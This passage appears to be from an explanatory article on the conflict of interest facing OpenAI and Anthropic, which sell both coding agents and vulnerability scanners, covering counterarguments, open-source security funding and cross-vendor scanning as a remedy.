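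Suppose a developer asks Codex to build the shop's invoice preview page, and Codex leaves out the ownership check. Codex Security then finds the flaw, and Codex writes the patch. OpenAI can charge for all three jobs, and this conflict of interest weakens its incentive to make Codex write the page correctly the first time.

There is no evidence that either company deliberately lets its agent write insecure code. Customers compare coding agents closely, and a reputation for dangerous mistakes would probably cost a company more than it would earn from extra scans. Anthropic also has a separate plugin that checks code for common vulnerabilities while Claude is writing it, which should leave less for a later scan to find.

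The main reply to the charge is that defenders need these tools regardless of who causes the risk. OpenAI noted in its 2025 announcement of Aardvark that people already discover tens of thousands of new vulnerabilities each year. Human programmers introduced many of the flaws that AI has found in old open-source projects. If OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew their scanners, attackers could still use open-weight models, and defenders would have fewer ways to keep up. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said after Mozilla's work with Mythos that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively".

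This is a good argument for offering the tools, but it doesn't settle who should pay for them. The unpaid maintainer of a small library did nothing to make attacks cheaper and may still have to pay for each scan. Anthropic has put $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security, while OpenAI's own offer is $1 billion. Credits help recipients but also introduce them to the donor's products, and they cost the donor less than the same amount in cash because it pays only for the computing.

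Customers can reduce the conflict of interest by having one company's tool check another's work. Developers who write code with Codex could scan it with the Claude plugin, or run OpenAI's workflow on a Claude model. They could also add a SAST tool from a company that sells no coding agent and so earns nothing when an agent writes more code.
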